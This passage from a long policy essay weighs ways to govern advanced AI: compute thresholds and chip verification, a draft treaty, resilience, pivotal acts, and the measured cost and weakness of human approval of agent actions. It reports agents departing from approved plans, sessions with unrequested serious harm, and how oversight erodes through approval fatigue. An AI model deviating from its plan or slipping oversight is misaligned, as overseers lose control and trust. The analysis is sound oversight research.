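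Suppose an inspector visits the hospital and watches the technician approve patches all afternoon. After he leaves, the hospital could turn off the approval step without buying a chip or using more electricity. It could also be running a second copy of the system elsewhere without that step. Even an accurate log of approvals wouldn't show whether the technician had read what she approved or whether a small program had clicked the button for her.

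A large training run is much harder to hide. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building and a lot of power. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces the vast majority of those chips. Aguirre therefore thinks governments could verify a limit with the cooperation of a handful of large companies.

He also wants the chips to help enforce the limit. Each would contain a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A "governor" (by default the company that sold the chip) could check the chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The governor could also specify which other chips it may connect to, or license a fixed amount of computation at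 a time and refuse to renew the licence. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of this.

Scher and colleagues are less confident in remote controls. They think owners could evade them, for example by refusing to update a chip's software, and that inspectors currently need physical access. Their proposed treaty would give countries 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. It seems safer to assume that owners could evade remote controls if the opponent is a state with its own engineers, but Aguirre's controls may be good enough for companies that don't want to break the law.

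*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes rules based on the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously rather than the scale of its training, because training scale doesn't capture abilities that a model gains when it is running. Such rules would address human control much more directly. They could work for a company that sells access to an agent and keeps records, but a regulator would have no records from someone running a copy at home.

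Better chips might narrow this gap. Aguirre describes a way for hardware to prove that particular code and data went into a training run. If a similar method worked for finished systems, a chip might prove that the program it was running included an approval step, though it still couldn't prove that a person had thought about the decision.

### How a threshold wears out

Counting computation has a serious weakness, which is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

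C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at about 3. The table also shows what would happen at a rate of 6, for a capability that takes 10^25 operations at the start.

| Years later | Threefold improvement each year | Sixfold improvement each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 |

A rule that applies only to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations would therefore miss an equally capable system within a year. After three years, someone could train that system with 27 to 216 times less computation than the threshold.

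The limit on clusters weakens for the same reason. Sixteen H100s now need two years to perform 10^24 operations, but after three years of threefold improvement a year, they could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days. At the faster rate, they would need less than four days. To keep the same protection, regulators would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to less than one. They would then be monitoring individual computers, and AI's ingredients would be closer to ordinary goods such as glass and batteries.

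Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold improvement each year, that one idea equals nearly two years of progress. Regulators might get no warning of the next such jump.

This is why the treaty would also restrict research. Training above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, and countries would interview researchers and offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but think that limiting chips alone would only slow AI down. They estimate that the people with the necessary skills number in the thousands or tens of thousands, which makes monitoring possible. But restricting research makes the plan depend partly on what people know and write down, which inspectors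 can't count the way they count chips.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap as methods improve, but he concedes that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure. His cap starts a thousand times higher than the treaty's. If methods become three times more efficient each year, a system that needs 10^27 operations now would need only 10^24 in a little over six years. If they become six times more efficient each year, that would take a little under four years.

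Thresholds still have some use, because they delay a given capability and continue to apply to larger systems that need enormous training runs. Whether the delay outweighs its drawbacks depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Who stops a government that refuses

A limit on chips also needs someone to enforce it against countries that don't cooperate. Under the draft treaty, any member can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned has to allow access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must first approve the inspection. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to still rely on their own spies and satellites.

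If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, the treaty lets a member sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member should first try sanctions and other measures if there is time, and must publish its reasons and say when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but if its decisions still require consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Countries outside the treaty have made no promise, and the obvious danger is that one with nuclear weapons would retaliate.

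Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse. They think that if one company built superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also note that countries have accepted strict limits before, as when the major naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. This shows that countries can agree to give up weapons they already have, but battleships are easier to find than algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't yet the political will for their own treaty and propose building up to it in stages.

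### Preparing for the capability to spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should mostly stop trying to deny people the capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They expect AI to remain a technology that people use for their own ends, so they worry more about terrorists, criminals and concentrated power than about a superintelligence escaping control.

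They object that denial can't last. Many people already know how to build capable models, the cost keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licence. Denial also creates single points of failure. If society relies on keeping a model secret and someone steals it, the whole defence fails at once. If only a few companies may build strong models, most products will depend on the same models and share their weaknesses, much as a single worm could infect huge numbers of Windows computers in the 2000s.

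Resilience puts defences closer to the point of attack. For example, a supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a would-be bioterrorist whether he got his instructions from an AI system or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who use AI to find faults in their own programs. They think people who disagree about superintelligence can support all of these. They also favour open models and competition between regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one.

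Their best evidence comes from computer security. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes automated tools that have found software faults at superhuman scale for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, and attackers have used them, but defenders gained more, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while teenagers could take down major websites.

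They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, saying AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Aguirre says almost the opposite about chips. Both are partly right, because they are thinking of different actors. A company or state that wants to train a leading model needs an enormous number of chips, which governments can make hard to get. An extortionist who downloads a finished model needs far fewer. Denial is therefore most promising before a dangerous model exists and very weak once its developer has released it.

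### Whether the defences would arrive in time

Scher and colleagues think resilience is worthwhile but not enough. They argue that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could have the advantage at first. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, though a long list of possible inventions makes it more plausible.

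Kapoor and Narayanan think the public is at most a few months behind the leading models, while ARPA-H says that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. If attackers can exploit a fault six months after defenders discover it, and the patch takes twelve months to reach every hospital pump, the last hospitals are exposed for six months. Denying attackers the capability for another six months would close that gap, and so would faster patching. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably take the short lead as a reason to invest in defence, but a few months of denial could matter a great deal if defenders need that time to finish patching.

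They also explain why governments haven't done more. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and industries to work together for a long time, and they think the American government is bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier. Their own strategy therefore depends on an ability they say is missing, although the treaty would probably require even more of it.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development combines denial with defence. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Even if people will eventually invent everything, the order matters, because a vaccine is much more useful before the disease than after it. Bostrom doesn't think this solves the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

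Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to accelerate technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He prefers defences that protect everyone without requiring a central authority to decide who the good people are. This avoids much of the surveillance in Bostrom's proposal, but it only works where such defences exist. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin also considers keeping a form of denial in reserve for emergencies, and describes a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

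In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered a harder case. He asked whether careful people who had learned to build AGI they could control could protect everyone from somebody else's uncontrolled AGI. He was pessimistic because the careful people would supervise their systems and obey the law, while an uncontrolled system would act without supervision or regard for the law. It might also need to find only one weak point, while the defenders would have to protect all of them. Better software would help, but defenders can't protect people against bribery or a new disease as easily as they can fix a software flaw.

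### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic did a modest version of this in 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and maintainers of important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from the general public. These companies and maintainers could use it to find and fix faults in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

Giving defenders early access denies the capability to others for a short time while the defenders prepare. It doesn't require monitoring every chip in the world, and it works even if the capability spreads later, provided the fixes reach people first. Its value depends on who gets access. A large software company can act on a list of a thousand faults much faster than a small hospital, which may have no one to read it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme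 important but insufficient, and they want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

Adding more organisations would help with that, but each one also adds a chance of theft. If each organisation had, as a made-up figure, a 1 percent chance of letting the model or its findings leak during the head start, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 percent with 12 organisations and about 63 percent with 100. A company can reduce the damage by keeping the model on its own computers and letting defenders use it remotely, but the faults they find can still leak.

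The head start also ends when the company releases the model or somebody else builds a similar one. Finding faults early doesn't help against an attack already under way, when defenders may have to respond faster than a person can think.

### When there is no time to ask

A defender who waits for approval may lose to an attacker who doesn't. Navies have faced this problem for decades. A missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres from the ship. It then arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at 900. A last-ditch gun such as the American Phalanx can hit it only in roughly the final two kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in about seven seconds and the faster one in about two.

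Nobody can study a proposed shot and approve it in two seconds, so the crew switches the gun to automatic when they expect an attack and watch in case they have to intervene. They decide when the gun can fire on its own instead of approving each shot, which makes them humans on the loop rather than in the loop. They can still choose the wrong setting. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, its Phalanx wasn't in automatic mode. But in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen.

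A ship's gun has one narrow job, and few friendly objects in the open sea look like an incoming missile. On a hospital network, attacks are harder to tell apart from normal activity. Suppose an intruder's agent needs ten minutes to get from the first break-in to the infusion pumps, and the hospital's own agent notices it after one. The hospital's technician is in time if she approves a response within five minutes, but not if she is asleep and takes half an hour. If the intruder's agent improves until it needs only two minutes, even a five-minute approval is too late.

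The hospital could approve some responses in advance. It might let the agent disconnect the pumps from the network immediately, since they can keep running on their current settings, but require approval before it restarts them. This is a sensible compromise, because staff can reconnect a pump that the agent disconnects by mistake. However, an attacker could exploit it by raising false alarms until the agent had disconnected half the hospital's pumps. The agent would also be less useful against attacks that the hospital hadn't anticipated when it chose which responses to approve.

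Much defensive work leaves time for human review. A technician can take her time over a patch if no attacker has found the fault yet, and a laboratory can wait a day for someone to check a DNA order. More preparation also leaves fewer decisions to make within minutes. Gwern attributed the pressure to leave the human out mainly to competition, but when an attack gets through, defenders who have no wish to compete face it too.

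AI that only answers questions may not be enough to defend the world against a rogue agent. Bengio and colleagues designed such a system, yet they accept that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to fight a rogue one. Their system could help people build that agent and check its plans beforehand. During the fight, the agent would probably have to act without waiting for human approval, so people would be relying on its disposition.

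### One act to stop everyone else

A pivotal act, the single use of a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, would combine denial and defence. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the world's advanced AI chips. He offers it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan.

A pivotal act is attractive because it doesn't need anybody's cooperation. The treaty fails if an important country refuses to join and can't be stopped, and resilience fails if one irreversible attack gets through. If you believe that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, and that governments won't agree in time, a pivotal act may look like the only option left. It would also remove the need to persuade every developer to keep a human in control, because it would leave no other developers.

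But it requires enormous trust in one AI system. A person could approve the overall plan, but probably couldn't check the design of the machines or everything they would do once released. If the system had misunderstood its instructions, nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake. An obedient system would reduce that risk, but whoever gave the order would have the power to disarm every rival and might go further. And if several groups could carry out such an act, the one that most underestimated the danger would be the most likely to try, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

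The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. If a company intends to disable everyone else's computers, its rivals have a reason to race it, and governments have a reason to treat it as an enemy. They will also be less willing to share safety research with it. A plan meant for the worst case could therefore make that case more likely, even if nobody carried it out.

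A single act might not be enough, either. If only the chips were destroyed, people could use the remaining factories to make more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole supply chain were destroyed too, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild it. If methods kept improving threefold a year over that decade, the computation needed for a given system would fall by a factor of about 59,000. Research would presumably be much slower without chips to experiment on, but it could continue. Whoever had carried out the act would then have to keep watching everyone else, which would make them something like a world government that nobody had chosen.

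The treaty's protective actions might involve some of the same sabotage. But governments would have agreed beforehand on what justified an attack and when it had to end, and they wouldn't need a superintelligence to carry it out.

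## What it costs to keep a person in the loop

If keeping a person in control had almost no drawbacks, most firms and governments would have little reason to stop, and limits on chips would be useful mainly against people who want to do harm. If it makes a system many times slower, even careful developers will be tempted to drop it. The size of the drawbacks depends on how long the person takes and whether their attention improves the result.

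### A hundred approvals

Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to explain why people would want agents, also shows how much approvals slow an agent down. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps of six seconds each to patch a ward's pumps, and the technician takes 30 seconds to approve each step. The agent's work takes 10 minutes and the approvals take 50, so the job takes an hour, six times as long as it would without them.

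Now suppose a new model does each step in 0.6 seconds. The job takes 51 minutes with approvals and one minute without them. The technician still works at the same speed, but leaving her out now makes the job 51 times faster.

| | Six seconds per step | 0.6 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| She approves all 100 steps | 60 minutes | 51 minutes |
| She approves five steps | 12.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
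| She approves nothing | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

In general, if the agent takes n steps of s seconds each, and a person spends a seconds on each of k approvals, then leaving her out speeds up the job by a factor of

1 + (k × a) / (n × s)

As agents get faster, s shrinks and the factor grows, unless people also approve fewer steps or approve them faster. Approving only five steps brings the factor down from 6 to 1.25 with the old model, and from 51 to 3.5 with the new one. Even selective approval slows the new model more relative to its unsupervised speed, although the delay is still two and a half minutes. That delay would be a serious handicap when defending against an intruder's agent, but it hardly matters for a patch that can be installed at any time overnight.

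The agent could start on another ward while it waits, but the technician's attention is still limited. In an eight-hour shift she could approve every step of nine such jobs, or five steps in each of 192. The wait will also be longer than 30 seconds if she is at lunch when the request arrives.

The added time depends heavily on how many steps need a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, which are single uses of a software tool by an agent, and judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible. If the technician approved only the irreversible steps, a 100-step job would need 0.8 approvals on average, adding about 24 seconds. The new model's one-minute job would then take about 1.4 minutes.

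That is probably too hopeful for a hospital. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes, and Anthropic's own model judged them. Somebody also has to recognise an irreversible step before the agent takes it. Restarting an infusion pump looks reversible on a network diagram, but interrupting the infusion can permanently harm the patient.

### Whether the person improves the result

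Waiting for a slow human approver might be worthwhile if the approver improves the work, and chess was long the favourite example of people and machines doing better together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a rapid match without computers shortly before. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and programs, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than the player's strength.

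That advantage hasn't lasted. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that overruling them in an ordinary game is usually a mistake. People may still add something in correspondence chess, where they have days to decide which lines the program should examine, but nearly all top games there end in draws, so it's hard to tell. Chess went through roughly the temporary period of human-computer partnership that Licklider expected for thinking in general.

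Chess is one game with clear rules, so it would be rash to generalise from it alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It compared each combination with whichever had done better alone.

On average, the combinations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the better of the human or the AI working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). If scores follow a normal distribution, an average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of what the better party achieves alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combinations did better at creating content, such as text or images.

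The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and people alone 55 percent, but people who decided with the AI's help reached only 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. People who are better at the task than the AI can tell when to trust it, while people who are worse sometimes overrule it when it is right and sometimes accept its mistakes without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. This fits the off-switch game, where asking a less reliable human wasn't worthwhile.

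These experiments ended in 2023, and AI systems have become better than people at many more tasks since then. If the pattern still holds, adding a person to a decision should now make it worse more often than it did. However, an approval step is mainly meant to prevent serious mistakes, not to raise average accuracy. The technician could make a hundred routine decisions slightly worse and still be worth having if she stopped one disaster.

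In a newer trial, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks with its agent, Claude Code, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. They refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

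The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check let through. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

This result calls for caution because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A technician who has seen a pump stop mid-infusion has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its supporting data come from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 percent of the sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those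 who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What people do with the approve button

Claude Code used to ask its users for permission very often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93 percent of requests at that point, and later accepted 97 percent.

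A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97 percent of the commands were harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. The planted commands are much better evidence, because reviewers should have rejected all of them.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, and a bad plan wastes more of their time. Checking a plan also takes little time, so by Amdahl's law a faster model can still shorten the whole job considerably. If the technician spent five minutes on the plan for the 100-step job and then let the agent run, the job would take 15 minutes with the old model and six with the new one. But she wouldn't catch an agent that departed from its plan, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

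Approving single commands looks like a poor use of time. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes 30 seconds. A perfect reviewer would stop one dangerous command for every eight hours and 20 minutes of approvals. At the testers' average catch rate, stopping one would take 61 hours, and at their lower rate late in a session it would take 167.

If people click through requests in two seconds each instead of 30, 100 approvals add only about three minutes to the ten-minute job, mostly because nobody is reading the requests. A firm could truthfully report that keeping a human in the loop adds little delay, even though the human might be preventing almost nothing.

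There is one rough estimate of how much these approvals reduce output in practice. Anthropic says that among the business customers who adopted the automated check, its users complete about 25 percent more code changes. If the check caused the whole difference, approving by hand would reduce a programmer's output by a fifth. That is a real disadvantage, though much smaller than the sixfold difference in the example. The true reduction could be smaller still, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch.

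Many users had already loosened the default permissions themselves. As of June 2026, about half of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request, and Anthropic considers many of these rules about as permissive as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely.

The share of sessions in which users let every action through roughly doubles with experience, to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between two user messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop).

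Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of tool calls. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 percent for complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. People supervise hard tasks less partly because there are too many steps to approve. These figures are the model's own estimates, and they exclude any review after the agent has finished.

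### When the queue gets too long

Humans can drop out of the loop without anyone deciding to remove them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

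The company reached its target after ten months. By then its developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself.

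There were so many more changes that the total number with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, which meant more work for reviewers. But the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold.

AI-written code also lost time in review. When He and colleagues compared code changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to completion.

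The data show no clear sign that the missing reviews did harm. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. Much of the old review may have been catching very little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. For example, developers would not reverse a change because of a security flaw that nobody has found yet.

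This was also a single company, one that was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for the tools. Its experience suggests how a well-meaning firm could still become a partial non-adopter. It set a target for output but none for review, and the easiest way to reduce the review backlog was to send less work to people.

### Agents that can do more by themselves

The stakes of each approval are also changing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Measured by downloads, the share of use going to tools that change something rose from 27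 to 65 percent.

Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or web browser. Approval steps are harder to design for these tools. The hospital could easily require approval for a tool that only restarts pumps, but a tool that clicks anywhere on a screen might restart a pump or open a calendar, and the software would have to work out which before it could ask for approval.

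Stein's figures measure what agents could do, not how closely people supervised them. An agent may never have used a downloaded tool, and Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how its owner sets it up. Software also accounts for 90 percent of the downloads, so the trend may not extend to hospitals or banks.

In some products, the designers have made that choice for the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found five that a user can't easily stop or redirect once they have started on a request, including two of the five browser agents. Chat assistants mostly still take a set of actions and then wait for the next message.

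OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through ordinary chat apps, shows how quickly people will take up an agent that acts for them. In early 2026, it and its derivatives became some of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. Many users simply wanted something to deal with their email, and competition didn't force them to adopt it. Because each owner runs a separate copy, no company could switch approvals back on for everyone, as Anthropic could for Claude Code. However, OpenClaw's growth includes people who tried it for a weekend as well as people who gave it a bank password, so its popularity doesn't show how many owners let it act without asking.

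### Where people are still needed

Records of how programmers use agents suggest that the person in the loop is still more than a formality. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In half of all turns in the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to what it had done. Across all the agents, developers saved only 59 percent of the agent-written code to their projects.

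Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3 percent of turns, less often than its users interrupted it. In Anthropic's own data, the agent asked more often than people interrupted. The difference may come from who was using it, since developers who publish their logs are unlikely to be typical. In both cases, people corrected the work far more often than a 97 percent approval rate would suggest, objecting to results and plans rather than to individual commands.

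Baumann and colleagues also have evidence that a person and an agent working together can be cheaper than leaving the work to the agent. They compared sessions in which both contributed with sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the saved code, which they call vibe coding.

| Typical session | Agent wrote nearly everything | Both wrote code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 saved lines | $2.71 | $0.92 |
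| Time for 100 saved lines | 10.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The first two rows are medians and the last is a rate, based on flaws that an automatic scanner detected.

If the human's involvement caused these differences, the simple version of Amdahl's law would not hold, because it assumes that the agent takes the same steps whether or not anyone is watching. An agent that misunderstands the task at step 3 wastes the next 97 steps, and a person who notices at step 5 prevents most of that waste. In the 100-step example, suppose that one unsupervised run in four goes wrong near the start and has to be done again. With the old model, the average unsupervised run then takes 12.5 minutes, the same as a run with five approvals that prevent the mistake. With the new model, it takes 1.25 minutes, against 3.5 with approvals. Avoiding wasted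 work is therefore a good reason to keep a person involved while agents are slow and make mistakes, but a weaker one as they get faster, unless the mistakes do damage that a second attempt can't undo.

The comparison between the two kinds of session isn't a fair one, because people may leave whole projects to an agent when they can't write the code themselves or don't much care about the result. The measured time also excludes any coding the user did before or after the session. Users' behaviour doesn't suggest that they find collaboration more efficient either, because vibe coding grew from under 20 percent of sessions in February to over half in the most recent months.

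Anthropic employees intervened less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Outside programming, the trend is less clear. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude had become slightly more collaborative since the previous autumn.

The evidence so far suggests that having a person approve every step slows work a lot, and that the relative delay grows as models get faster. Such approval also seems to prevent few problems. Reviewing only plans, results and a few irreversible steps causes much less delay and often improves the work, at least in programming. A rival would therefore gain a lot by dropping step-by-step approval, but perhaps not much yet by dropping these more limited reviews.

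### Measuring the price

None of these studies randomly assigned people to work with or without approving the agent's actions and then measured all the consequences. A trial could do this by giving similar jobs to four groups: one would approve every step, one would approve the plan and any irreversible steps, one would rely on an automated check, and one would let the agent run freely. The researchers would record how long each job took and how many minutes of human attention it used. They would add the time people later spent repairing mistakes, because leaving it out would understate the time needed when the agent runs freely.

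They would then have to repeat the same jobs with each new model, because the dispute is about whether the cost of human control rises, and a single trial would show only this year's cost. If selective approval cost 25 percent in the first trial and 250 percent two models later, Gwern's case that tools will lose out to agents would look much stronger. If the cost stayed near 25 percent because people learned to check fewer and better-chosen steps, a regulator might reasonably expect firms to accept it.

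Rare disasters are hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, telling a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one of two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 jobs in each group. Planting mistakes on purpose avoids this problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that are materially wrong, with the action blocked so that nothing happens if they approve. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It argues that if the approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest.

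For a person on the loop, the same paper proposes measuring how long she takes to notice an alert, how long she needs to take over competently, and what the agent does in the meantime. An emergency stop is of little use if she needs ten minutes to take over and the agent can finish in one.

The trial would have to run for months, because attention fades and habits change slowly. It should also include work other than programming, where a mistake may be harder to undo and the person may have information the agent can't access. A hospital could start on its own by adding one obviously bad patch to the technician's queue each week, with installation blocked, and counting how many she approves.

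## How soon others get the capability and what they can do with it

Keeping a capability from others achieves much more if they would otherwise need ten years to get it than if they can download it within a year. How long they wait depends on who they are. An extortionist probably has to wait until someone releases a good open-weight model, while a hostile state might steal a closed one. The value of the delay also depends on what they can do with the capability once they have it. Even a short delay is enough if defenders have fixed the faults that an attacker's model would find by the time the attacker gets it.

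### How far open models trail closed ones

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the world's leading models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. Its previous estimate of the average lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

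The rule for "not significantly better" is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so the two could count as level under a rule like this. If Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

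Epoch thinks its figure may still be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, since the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

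Skill at breaking into computers matters more for an attack on a hospital than a general score does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on such skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

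AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its set-up to them. Even so, the lag had shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025.

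Later estimates are similar. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), citing AISI's work, gave the lag as four to six months.

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 did so on at least one test within months. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that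 small could easily be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear open ones, although this result also means its own lead was short.

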